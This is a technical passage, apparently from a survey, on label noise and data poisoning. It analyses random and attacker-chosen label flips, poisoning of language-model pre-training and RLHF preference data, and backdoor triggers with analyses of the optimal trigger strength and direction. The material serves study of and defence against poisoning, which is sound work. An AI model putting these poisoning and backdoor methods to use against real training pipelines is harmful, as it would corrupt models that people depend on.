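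In the three-point example that happens at $\lambda = 1$, where the hinge loss gives $\theta = (0.23, 0.03)$ despite the 10% flips:

| Point | Share of data | Score, logistic loss without penalty | Score, hinge loss with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 25% | 2.92 | 0.23 |
| $(0.05, 0.25)$ | 25% | 1.03 | 0.019 |
| $(0.05, -0.05)$ | 50% | −0.03 | 0.010 |

The two results are consistent because Long and Servedio ruled out limiting the sum of absolute weights as a remedy, while the remedy that works penalizes the squares of the weights.

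Van Rooyen and colleagues also ran the example with $\gamma = 0.5$, 800 training points and almost no penalty. The hinge loss averaged 15% test error with 10% of labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped, while the unhinged loss made no errors at either rate. With 49% flipped, the unhinged loss's error rose to 34%, as expected when the noise multiplies the data requirement by 2,500.

A method that is unaffected by label noise can still be inaccurate. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) shows that minimising the unhinged loss can give 50% accuracy on noise-free data that a line separates perfectly. For example, suppose half the points are at $(1, 10)$ and half at $(1, -1)$, all labelled positive. Using their mean, $(1, 4.5)$, as the weight vector gives the second group a score of $-3.5$, although $(1, 0)$ would classify every point correctly. Strong regularisation has the same weakness because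 it leads to the same mean vector. On one of the real datasets that van Rooyen and colleagues tried, the unhinged loss had 19% error on clean labels, against 5% for the hinge loss. With 20% of labels flipped, the unhinged loss still had 19% error, while the hinge loss had risen to 21%.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure in Long and Servedio's example comes from using linear classifiers, not from the loss or the algorithm. If $\eta(x)$ is the true probability that an email with features $x$ is spam, the probability of an observed spam label is $\rho + (1-2\rho)\eta(x)$. As long as $\rho$ is below 50%, this probability is above one half exactly when $\eta(x)$ is. A model that could set the score of each of the three points separately would give them all 2.2 and classify them all correctly.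 But such a flexible model needs more data and may also fit the wrong labels one by one.

### When one class has more errors than the other

People who report old newsletters as spam create errors in one direction only. Let spam lose its label with probability $\rho_+$ and legitimate mail with probability $\rho_-$. The probability of an observed spam label is then

$$\rho_- + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta(x),$$

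and it passes one half where

$$\eta(x) = \frac{\frac12 - \rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

Equal error rates put this threshold at one half, the correct value. If users mark 30% of legitimate mail as spam but never mark spam as legitimate, it falls to $0.2/0.7$, or 29%. A filter that learns the observed probabilities correctly will therefore send an email to the spam folder when its true chance of being spam is only 30%. With the normally distributed classes used earlier, the share of legitimate mail in the spam folder rises from 16% to 29%. Overall accuracy falls much less, from 84.1% to 81.7%, because the filter also catches more spam.

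Unequal rates can turn the learned vector as well. Repeating the calculation for the mean of label times features gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y\,x] = (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x] + (\rho_--\rho_+)\,\mathbb{E}[x].$$

The last term is zero if the program measures each feature relative to its overall average. Because raw word counts are never negative, the term is not zero for them, and the newsletter errors raise the weights of all common words.

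### Noise in the features

Errors can also affect the inputs. Suppose a response follows $y = \beta x$ plus some scatter, and the training data contains $x + u$ instead of $x$, where $u$ is independent noise with mean zero. Least squares divides the covariance of input and response by the variance of the input. The noise leaves the covariance at $\beta\sigma_x^2$ but raises the variance to $\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2$, so the fitted slope is

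$$\beta\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2}.$$

Statisticians call this attenuation. Noise in the response does not cause it, because such noise changes neither quantity on average. If only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples have noisy inputs, $\varepsilon\sigma_u^2$ replaces $\sigma_u^2$.

With several features, attenuation can also rotate the slope vector. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, true slopes of $(1,1)$, and noise of variance 1 in both, the first slope falls to $4/5 = 0.8$ and the second to $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. The vector $(0.8, 0.2)$ is 31 degrees away from $(1,1)$, although the noise is equally strong in every direction. The rotation comes from the unequal variances of the clean data, which also made the factor $H^{-1}$ magnify some shifts more than others.

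Noise with mean zero does not shrink the difference between two class averages, because it leaves both averages unchanged. Attenuation of slopes isn't always harmful. If future inputs carry the same noise as the training inputs, the smaller slopes give the best linear predictions. They cause harm only when the model is applied to cleaner data or when someone treats the slopes as facts about the world.

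### Networks learn the signal first

A neural network with enough parameters can fit every training label, right or wrong. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyzes mathematically how this happens in a two-layer convolutional network. Each input contains a signal that depends on the true label and a patch of random noise that is different for every example. Labels flip at fixed rates, which may differ between classes.

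In the first of two training stages, every example has a similar influence on the parameters. All the examples share the signal, and the correctly labelled majority outweighs the rest, whereas each noise patch is influenced only by its own example. By the end of this stage, the network assigns every example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones.

By then the network fits the clean examples well, so their gradients are small, while those of the mislabelled examples are still large. The network reduces the loss on a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples by memorising their noise patches. Once the training loss has converged, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates, so at least 10% if both rates are 20%. Without flipped labels, the same network still generalises well at the end of training.

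The experiments follow the same course. The researchers trained an image classifier on aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled pictures, measured against their wrong labels, first fell and then climbed to 100%. The researchers also used a method that highlights the pixels a prediction depends on. It picked out wings and outlines early in training, and background clutter later. The theory therefore supports stopping training at the end of the first stage. Nobody can calculate when that stage ends for a real network, but accuracy on held-out data is a practical guide.

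The lower bound on test error assumes that test inputs contain noise patches from the training set, which stand in for misleading features such as a recurring background. Fitting wrong labels can be almost harmless when new inputs share nothing with the memorised noise. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) studies linear classifiers that fit all their training labels, including the flipped ones. Their test error is at most the flip rate $\rho$ plus terms that vanish when the number of features is much larger than the number of examples and the signal is strong enough. No classifier can do better than $\rho$ on test labels with the same noise. The memorised noise does little harm because, in so many dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to any new input. The extra terms are proportional to $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, the same factor as in the sample-size calculation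 for averages.

Both analyses assume that labels are flipped at random. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* lists example-dependent and adversarial label errors as open problems.

### Random poison in language-model pre-training

Language models learn from text without separate labels, so random corruption of their training data means meaningless text. Halder and colleagues measured its effect by training pairs of models, one on clean web text and one on the same text with meaningless text mixed in. The models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the planned training runs were 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens long. The two models in each pair had the same architecture, number of training tokens and optimisation schedule.

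The poison consisted of short chat exchanges inserted at random positions. The user's message contained one unusual character repeated ten times, and the reply was text made from random bytes. A second version used French translations of English documents as replies. The researchers set the amount of poison relative to the clean tokens and then converted it to a share of all tokens, so their $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted fraction as defined here. They used a larger $\varepsilon$ than studies of backdoors because they wanted to see overall degradation.

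The gibberish always follows the same character, which gives a model a way to tell it apart from ordinary text. The comparison also holds total tokens fixed, so a poisoned model trains on slightly fewer clean tokens than its unpoisoned counterpart.

Every 500 steps, they tested both models on held-out clean text and compared their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The damage $\Delta$ is the relative increase. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, $\Delta$ is 5%. Over the range they tested, the results approximately followed a power law,

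$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

with an exponent $a$ that was not a whole number. The exponent determines how quickly the damage disappears as poison becomes rarer. Cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the damage 10-fold if $a = 1$, about 32-fold if $a = 1.5$, and 100-fold if $a = 2$.

At the end of the planned training runs, both $a$ and $C$ were larger in larger models. The exponent was near 1 early in training, then fell toward zero in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. An estimate of the damage from a given share of gibberish is therefore valid only for a particular model size and training length.

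**Whole powers in smooth problems.** In the earlier calculation, clean loss rose in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Under the same assumptions, the proof by Halder and colleagues also rules out fractional powers of $\varepsilon$, because the trained parameters are a power series in $\varepsilon$. Substituting that series into the clean loss gives another power series, which contains only whole powers.

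The theorem, however, applies only in the limit of very small $\varepsilon$. Over a limited range, a smooth sum can look like a fractional power. For example, if training stops early and leaves a linear term, the damage might be $\varepsilon + 20\varepsilon^2$, whose slope on a log-log plot is 1.2 at 1% poison, 1.5 at 5% and 1.7 at 10%. A fitted exponent between 1 and 2 is therefore weaker evidence against smoothness than the theorem might suggest.

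**Heavy tails and a cut-off.** The proposed way around the theorem is the trade-off described earlier for a learner that clips rare, extreme values, where a higher limit preserves more clean signal but lets in more poison. Halder and colleagues solve this exactly for a regression in which each example informs only one of the parameters, and the probability that a clean value exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$. With the best limit for each $\varepsilon$, the damage depends on how much data there is per parameter:

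- With ample data, every parameter receives a little poison among many clean examples, and the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.
- If the number of examples per parameter stays fixed as the model grows, poison reaches only a few parameters but shifts those a lot. The damage is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.

For $q = 2$ the exponents are 1 and 0.5, and simulations of the regression reproduced both exponents and the transition between them. But the poison in this model shifts every corrupted response in the same direction, by an amount that grows with the limit, so the calculation doesn't directly describe random noise such as gibberish.

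The link to language models is a modelling hypothesis. Training quickly settles the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply and takes much longer in flat ones, so Halder and colleagues treat training time $T$ as the cut-off. If there are enough nearly flat directions, the remaining clean error falls as $T^{-\beta}$, while the influence of the poison grows as $T^{\gamma}$. When the two effects balance, the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$.

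They checked one assumption by estimating the curvature of a 168-million-parameter model, and found evidence of the required excess of flat directions, although the estimate is unreliable for the flattest ones. They have not tested several other assumptions, including those about how the clean signal and the poison spread over these directions.

The derivation also doesn't match how the experiments were run. The balancing time gets longer as $\varepsilon$ falls, so the fractional exponent appears only if runs with less poison train for longer, but the experiments compared different amounts of poison at the same point in training. At a fixed time, the hypothesised formula reduces to a term in $\varepsilon$ plus a term in $\varepsilon^2$. If both terms are positive, the slope must lie between 1 and 2, which could fit the larger models but not the fall toward zero in the smaller ones.

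The measured law may not hold for very rare poison. In the exactly solved regression, the exponent can change from the ample-data value to the other one as $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the amount of data fixed. For $q = 2$, a tenfold cut in poison would then reduce the damage only about threefold, instead of tenfold.

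## Label flips chosen by an attacker

Random flips shrink the mean of the product of label and features without changing its direction. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can also change the direction with the same number of flips.

### From shrinkage to rotation

Write $z_i = y_i x_i$ for the label times the features of email $i$, and $\mu$ for the average of these vectors on clean data. Flipping one label turns $z_i$ into $-z_i$, which moves the average by $-2z_i/n$. Flipping a set $F$ that contains a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the emails therefore moves it by

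$$-2\varepsilon\,\bar z_F,$$

where $\bar z_F$ is the average of $z$ over the flipped emails. If the flips are random, $\bar z_F$ is close to $\mu$ and the result is $(1-2\varepsilon)\mu$, the shrinkage found earlier.

Let $u$ be a direction at right angles to $\mu$, along which $z$ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. To push the average toward $u$, the attacker flips the labels of the emails with the lowest values of $z\cdot u$. The lowest 5% lie below $-1.645$ and average $-2.06$, so flipping them moves the mean by $2 \times 0.05 \times 2.06 \approx 0.21$ standard deviations. Random flips don't move the mean along $u$ on average, though 50 random flips among 1,000 emails typically move it by 0.014 standard deviations in one direction or the other.

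For the normally distributed classes used earlier, the mean of $z$ is $(1,0)$, half the difference between the class averages. To tilt this mean upward, the attacker relabels spam that has a very low second feature as legitimate, and legitimate mail that has a very high one as spam. The filter then learns that a high second feature indicates spam.

| Labels flipped | Random flips | Chosen flips | Rotation | Accuracy after chosen flips |
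|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $(0.98, 0)$ | $(0.98, 0.05)$ | 3° | 84.1% |
| 5% | $(0.90, 0)$ | $(0.90, 0.21)$ | 13° | 83.5% |
| 10% | $(0.80, 0)$ | $(0.80, 0.35)$ | 24° | 82.0% |
| 20% | $(0.60, 0)$ | $(0.60, 0.56)$ | 43° | 76.8% |

Random flips would leave accuracy at 84.1% in every row, given unlimited data.

Chosen flips can also shrink the vector faster than random ones. If the attacker relabels the most typical examples, those with the highest values of $z$ along $\mu$, 5% of flips cut the length from 1 to 0.69, compared with 0.9 for random flips. About 21% are enough to reduce it to zero, whereas random flips need 50%.

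### The limit set by real examples

An attacker who only flips labels can't add or change emails. Someone who writes his own emails could get the same shift of 0.21 from 1% of the data by placing them about 21 standard deviations out. However many labels an attacker flips, the mean along $u$ cannot exceed the average absolute value of $z\cdot u$, which is 0.80 standard deviations for normal data. If a word occurs in no training email, flips cannot move that word's average.

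Low variance does not protect a weight in the same way. In the earlier regression with feature variances of 4 and 0.25, flipping 5% of the labels moves the mean by up to 0.41 for the high-variance feature and 0.10 for the low-variance one, but it moves their weights by up to 0.10 and 0.41, respectively. For an email one standard deviation from the average on either feature, the resulting change in score is at most 0.21.

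Neural networks complicate this limit. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced an attack that plants a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping 3% of the labels, without changing any pictures. Over three training runs, the network classified 99.7% of test pictures carrying the trigger, a faint wave pattern, as the attacker's chosen class, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell by about three percentage points. The trigger appears in none of the training pictures, but ordinary pictures vary slightly along such a pattern, and that may be enough for chosen labels to teach the network to respond to it.

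### Early attacks on support vector machines

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker can subvert the training of a support vector machine (SVM), and proposed a correction to make SVMs more robust. A year later, *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert) found that the corrected SVM withstood random label errors, but that errors chosen by an attacker still badly degraded it.

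Trying every possible set of flips to find the worst one is impractical even for small datasets. There are more than $7\times10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and the researchers stopped their exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their attack instead searches for labels that the original classifier fits badly but a new classifier can fit well. It alternates between training a classifier on the current labels and choosing the flips that best suit that classifier. This takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

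In one artificial example with 100 training points, 20 chosen flips tilted the boundary of a linear SVM by almost 90 degrees, while 20 random flips hardly changed the error. The two classes followed a curved pattern, which no straight boundary fits well.

In tests on ten real datasets, a linear SVM trained on 200 examples did no better than guessing once random flips reached 37% to 47% of the labels. Chosen flips had the same effect at 17% to 44%. For SVMs with curved boundaries, the ranges were 7% to 42% for random flips and 2% to 22% for chosen ones. These are averages over 60 repetitions, without error bars. On one dataset, random flips were slightly more effective against the linear SVM than the optimised attack.

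Against linear SVMs, flipping the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary worked about as well as the optimised attack, and slightly better on four of the ten datasets. This fits the calculation above, in which flipping the most typical examples does the most damage. The optimised attack was clearly stronger against models with curved boundaries.

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022, first published in 2015) later made the connection with rotation explicit. One of its attacks searches for the flips that most increase the angle between the clean and poisoned weight vectors. It draws a random boundary and favours flips that agree with it, so that they all push in the same direction. In the same experiments, the most effective attack raised the error of a curved-boundary SVM from 2.5% to 21.75% by flipping 20 of 200 labels.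 Limiting how extreme the features can be did not help, because the attacker never changes them.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) used a simpler search that tries every possible flip, retrains each time, keeps the flip that raises the error most, and repeats. Flipping 20 of 100 labels this way multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 to 6, depending on the dataset. Defenders can run the same kind of search and train against the flips it finds. All these attackers know the training data and the learning algorithm, and the training sets are tiny by current standards.

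### The fewest flips that change one prediction

Suppose the attacker only wants a particular email, $x_t$, to reach the inbox. For the learner that averages $z$, the score of $x_t$ is the average of $z_i\cdot x_t$, so each training email contributes separately, and flipping its label reverses the sign of its contribution. If four emails contribute 5, 3, 2 and −1, the total is 9, and flipping the first changes it to −1. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves that flipping the largest contributions first is optimal for learners like this one, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights. The number of flips this takes is also a certificate, because no smaller number can change the prediction.

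Most learners adjust their weights when the labels change, and an attacker may not know which learner the victim uses. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines robustness in a way that doesn't depend on the training program. Robustness is the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the attacker's answer on the test example. An equivalent definition, which is easier to work with, is the fewest mistakes that any linear classifier giving the attacker's answer makes on the original training labels.

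This number is hard to compute. Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether it is below a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other hard problems.

The proof starts from one of those problems, vertex cover. Some dots in a set are joined by lines, and the task is to find the fewest dots that together touch every line. Each dot becomes a training example labelled $-1$, with a 1 in a feature of its own. Each line becomes an example labelled $+1$, with 1s in the features of its two dots and in one extra feature. The test example has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as $-1$.

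Assume for now that the classifier has no constant term. The attacker's goal requires the extra feature's weight to be negative. A line's example can then stay positive only if at least one of its two dots has a positive weight, which requires flipping that dot's label. The attacker could flip the line's label instead, but flipping the label of one of its dots also takes one flip and may let other lines' examples stay positive too. The attacker can therefore use the fewest flips by flipping the labels of a smallest set of dots that touches every line.

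The published proof allows a constant term but doesn't account for its effect. With every weight at 6 and a constant of −10, the classifier fits all the original labels and already gives the answer the attacker wants, so no flips are needed. Adding more all-zero examples labelled $+1$ than the attacker is allowed to flip fixes the proof, because the constant then can't be negative. The construction also needs a feature for every dot. With a small, fixed number of features, a computer can list in a reasonable time all the ways a linear boundary divides the examples.

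Flips in language-model training data lead to a similar problem. Developers often train on pairs of answers, each pair labelled with the answer a person preferred. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that, for a simplified model, flipping a pair's label changes the gradient by a fixed vector, a multiple of the difference between the two answers' features. An attacker who wants to produce a particular model must choose existing pairs whose vectors add up to the required total. Deciding whether such a set of pairs exists is NP-hard, and for some target models there isn't one. The lengths of these vectors are known before training starts, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses them to identify the pairs whose flips could do the most harm.

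**An integer program and two bounds.** For small datasets, a solver can find the exact robustness. Let $\delta_i$ be 1 if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $y_t$ be the answer he wants, and let $M$ be a very large number. The solver chooses $\theta$, the constant $b$ and the $\delta_i$ to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i \delta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_t(\theta\cdot x_t+b)>0,\qquad y_i(\theta\cdot x_i+b)+M\delta_i>0 .$$

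When $\delta_i$ is 0, the classifier must get example $i$ right. When it is 1, the term $M$ cancels that requirement. The time needed can grow exponentially with the number of examples, so for larger datasets Gupta and colleagues calculate two bounds:

- For the lower bound, they divide the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add the results. Any classifier for the whole dataset makes at least the minimum number of mistakes on each part.
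- For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test example with the attacker's label, train an ordinary linear classifier and count the original training examples it gets wrong.

In one example, relabelling two 0s as 4s in a training set of 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s made it possible for a linear classifier to fit all the labels and read another 0 as a 4. Ordinary training might not produce that classifier. When the researchers made the flips behind their upper bounds and retrained, the attack succeeded for only 17% of the test digits.

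They tested 15 datasets, five of them text collections represented in two ways. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels for the digits to about 31% for loan applications. Low bounds tended to go with low success rates:

| Datasets | Average upper bound, share of training labels | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, letters, essays (two versions), census | 1% to 4% | 17% to 55% |
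| Speech (two versions) | 9% to 11% | 54% to 61% |
| The other eight | 13% to 32% | 93% to 100% |

The bounds also vary widely around their averages. For the digits, the mean upper bound was 10.8 flips, with a standard deviation of 19.3. The lower bounds were usually close to zero, and their average exceeded one flip in only four datasets. For the census data, the lower bound averaged 87 flips and the upper bound 2,542, but the median lower bound was 0, so the true robustness of most test points could be almost anywhere between the two bounds.

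High values can also be misleading. If no linear boundary separates the clean data, the count includes every example that even the best classifier gets wrong, and an attacker doesn't have to flip those. On one collection of film reviews, the average upper bound was 1,758 flips, but an older method that uses knowledge of the victim's model found sets averaging 67 flips, which worked 61% of the time. The definition is therefore better at showing that a dataset might be vulnerable than that it is safe. Relabelling examples to match their nearest neighbours, a defence proposed by Paudice and colleagues, raised the average robustness of only two of the 15 datasets.

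### Flipping a rare class

Overall accuracy is an average over classes. If class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the test data and the model gets a fraction $a_c$ of it right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_c \beta_c\, a_c .$$

A model's overall accuracy is the sum of $\beta_c a_c$ over all classes, where $\beta_c$ is the fraction of examples in class $c$ and $a_c$ is the model's accuracy on that class. An attack that harms only class $c$ can therefore reduce overall accuracy by at most $\beta_c a_c$, which is at most $\beta_c$. A rare class also takes few flips to corrupt. If an attacker flips a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all the labels, all in class $c$, this corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon/\beta_c$ of that class.

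In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested this on about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen trucks as cars and trained a small neural network. The network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

The 48 flips are 0.5% of the dataset but 26% of the roughly 182 trucks used for training. The result comes from three training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 100%. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 39 trucks.

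The baseline is also questionable. According to Dahme, the clean network mistook almost no trucks for cars. If it recognised them as trucks, an attack that made it misclassify 96% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported accuracy did not change. Either the other classes improved by the same amount or the clean network was already getting many trucks wrong. A network that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, so an accuracy of 87.6% is weak evidence of how well the network handled the rarer classes.

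The earlier calculation for one-sided label errors supports the same conclusion. If 26% of trucks are relabelled and the only alternative is "car", a network that learns the observed probabilities should still answer "truck" whenever the true probability is above $0.5/0.74$, or 68%, so it should still classify easily recognised trucks correctly. The near-total collapse suggests that the network could not easily distinguish most trucks from cars, or that the remaining 134 examples were too few to learn from. At the highest poisoning rate, 2%, the planned 192 flips exceed the number of training trucks, yet the success rate was again 95.7%.

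The cap on visible loss doesn't depend on these results, but it assumes that the other classes are unaffected. Whether a loss below the cap escapes notice depends on the size of the test set. If the test set contained 15% of the recordings, as the truck numbers suggest, the standard error of its accuracy would be about 0.9 points, and a drop of 2.6 points might well stand out. The drop from an attack on a class that makes up 0.5% of the data would not. Reporting accuracy for each class reveals either attack, provided that the test labels are clean and the test set has enough examples of the class.

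### Linear models and random forests

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared three kinds of model on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Two were linear, logistic regression and a linear SVM. The third was a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Although they describe label flipping as an attack, they chose the examples at random and gave each a random wrong label. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

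| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Linear SVM, digits | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Random forest, digits | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Logistic regression, clothing | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Linear SVM, clothing | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Random forest, clothing | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

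Khan and Abusaqer used 8,000 training pictures, 2,000 test pictures and a single random seed, and they report no error bars. With 2,000 test pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 1 point, so the forest's accuracy losses are too small to distinguish from zero. The linear models' losses are mostly well above the standard error, but the SVM's apparent recovery on clothing between 10% and 20% is probably noise.

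The linear models had 784 pixel weights but only about 800 examples for each class, so sampling error from the wrong labels probably explains much of their loss of accuracy. In a random forest, scattered wrong labels mislead different trees in different places, and the trees' vote removes most of the resulting errors. An attacker who relabelled a group of similar pictures would mislead many trees in the same place, but the experiment did not test this. Khan and Abusaqer caution that their result does not show random forests to be robust to poisoning in general.

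## Shifts toward a chosen direction

An attacker who can change features as well as labels chooses the direction and strength of the shift. If the filter subtracts class averages, a stronger shift always helps the attacker. Most training programs minimise a loss instead, and a stronger shift can then weaken the attack.

### Two classes and a trigger

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) calculates the effect for two equally common classes, normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The attacker takes negative examples that make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training set, adds a vector $\alpha u$ to their features and relabels them as positive. The unit vector $u$ is the direction of the shift, and $\alpha$ is its strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the attack is label flipping. In the spam filter, the attacker adds a trigger to legitimate emails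 and marks them as spam, so that the filter will later send any email with the trigger to the spam folder.

The learner minimises the squared loss $\frac12(1-y\,\theta\cdot x)^2$ plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}|\theta|^2$. The attacker wants a large alignment $u\cdot\theta$, which is the amount that one unit of trigger adds to an email's score. If the trigger direction has almost no overlap with the direction that separates the classes, the average alignment is approximately

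$$u\cdot\theta \approx \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}.$$

The constants depend on $a = \mu^\top R\mu$ and $b = u^\top R u$, where $R = (\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}$:

$$A = \tau\varepsilon b\,(1+2\tau(1-\varepsilon)a),\quad B = 1+\tau a,\quad C = \tau\varepsilon b\,(1+\tau(1-\varepsilon)a).$$

The number $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when examples greatly outnumber features. The constants do not depend on $\alpha$, so the alignment at first grows in proportion to $\alpha$, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then declines roughly as $1/\alpha$.

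With plenty of data and no penalty, the spam classes used earlier, which have $\mu = (1,0)$ and variance 1 in every direction, give an alignment of $0.145\alpha/(2+0.0975\alpha^2)$ when the trigger lies along the second feature and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. The last column of the table shows what happens to legitimate emails if the attacker can add only a trigger of strength 3 once the filter is in use.

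| Training strength $\alpha$ | Learned vector | Rotation | Rotation if the filter only averages | Triggered emails sent to spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0.45, 0)$ | 0° | 0° | 16% |
| 1 | $(0.45, 0.07)$ | 9° | 3° | 30% |
| 2 | $(0.46, 0.12)$ | 15° | 6° | 42% |
| 4.5 | $(0.47, 0.16)$ | 19° | 14° | 52% |
| 10 | $(0.48, 0.12)$ | 14° | 29° | 41% |
| 20 | $(0.49, 0.07)$ | 8° | 48° | 29% |

The decline happens because training only has to bring the poisoned emails' scores to about 1. Without the trigger they would score about $-0.49$ on average, so the trigger has to add about 1.49. At strength 20, a weight of $1.49/20$, or about 0.07, is enough, and a larger weight would increase the loss. The filter therefore learns a small weight for a strong trigger, which is of little use to an attacker whose trigger has to be weak later. This restriction is realistic because a sticker on a stop sign,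 for example, can only be so large.

The best trigger strength depends on how much data the attacker corrupts. At 1% corruption, it rises from 4.5 to 10, and the highest alignment the attacker can reach falls from 0.16 to 0.07. With a strong trigger, corrupting more data may not help. At strength 20, raising the corrupted fraction from 10% to 30% lowers the alignment from 0.072 to 0.070.

The logistic loss has no such closed formula, but the alignment provably still peaks at a finite strength. Beyond the peak, it falls at least as fast as $\log\alpha/\alpha$, because poisoned emails that the model already classifies confidently barely change the weights.

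### Why clean accuracy rises

In the table, the first coordinate of the learned vector rises from 0.45 to 0.49 as the trigger gets stronger. With no trigger, the relabelled emails cancel part of the real signal, as any flipped labels do. With a strong trigger, the filter can tell the relabelled emails apart from clean mail, so they interfere less. The component along $\mu$ provably keeps rising with $\alpha$.

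Accuracy doesn't have to rise with it. In the example, accuracy falls from 84.1% without a trigger to 82.7% at strength 4.5, because the vector rotates, and recovers to 83.9% at strength 20. With unlimited data, only the vector's direction affects accuracy, so lengthening its component along $\mu$ doesn't help by itself.

With limited data, the learned vector also contains random errors in many other directions, which add noise to every score. A longer component along $\mu$ reduces the effect of this noise on accuracy. If the noise has a variance of 0.05 and the rotation is negligible, raising the component from 0.45 to 0.487 increases accuracy from 81.5% to 81.8%. For real pictures, with about one feature for every three examples, sampling noise was estimated to make up about 20% of the variance of the scores, and the trigger direction less than 0.5%. Under those conditions the noise affects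 accuracy more than the rotation does, and clean accuracy rises with trigger strength.

The comparison is between weak and strong triggers at the same corrupted fraction. Stronger triggers only bring accuracy back toward its level without poison.

### The direction in which clean data varies least

Of the three constants, only $A$ and $C$ depend on the trigger direction, and they do so only through $b$. At any fixed strength, alignment increases with $b$, which is largest in the direction where the clean data varies least. If the second feature in the spam example had variance 0.25 instead of 1, a trigger of strength 1 would produce an alignment of 0.24 instead of 0.07. The peak alignment would double to 0.33 and occur at strength 2.3 instead of 4.5.

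However, 2.3 is about 4.5 standard deviations of the less variable feature, so the best trigger is equally unusual relative to clean data in both cases. Without a penalty on the weights, rescaling each feature to variance 1 would make the two problems identical. An attacker therefore gains from using low-variance directions when the limit is on the total change to the features, but not when the limit is on the change measured in standard deviations.

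### Agreement with real pictures

The researchers tested the theory on about 12,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and cars, holding out a fifth for testing. They relabelled some aeroplanes as cars, equal to 5% of the training set, and brightened a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner of each. They varied the strength of this trigger from 0 to 1.5 in training but kept it at 0.5 in testing. A strength of 0.5 brightens each colour value in the patch by about 14% of its full range.

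With logistic regression, as training strength increased, clean accuracy rose steadily and the attack's success rate rose and then fell. The equations and artificial normally distributed data with the same averages and covariance gave nearly the same curves. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, showed both patterns too. In a separate test with 20 trigger directions, attacks on ResNet-18 worked best along directions in which the pictures varied little.

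The theory covers linear models and convex losses, so it agrees with the ResNet-18 results only in the shape of the curves. Because all the image experiments use the same two classes, they don't show whether the peak also appears with many classes or less regular triggers.

### When one example is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves that one poisoned example with a sufficiently long feature vector can plant a backdoor, even if the attacker has never seen the clean data.

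The proof for linear classifiers uses the hinge loss, with training minimising

$$\tfrac12|\theta|^2 + K\sum_i \max(0,\,1-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i).$$

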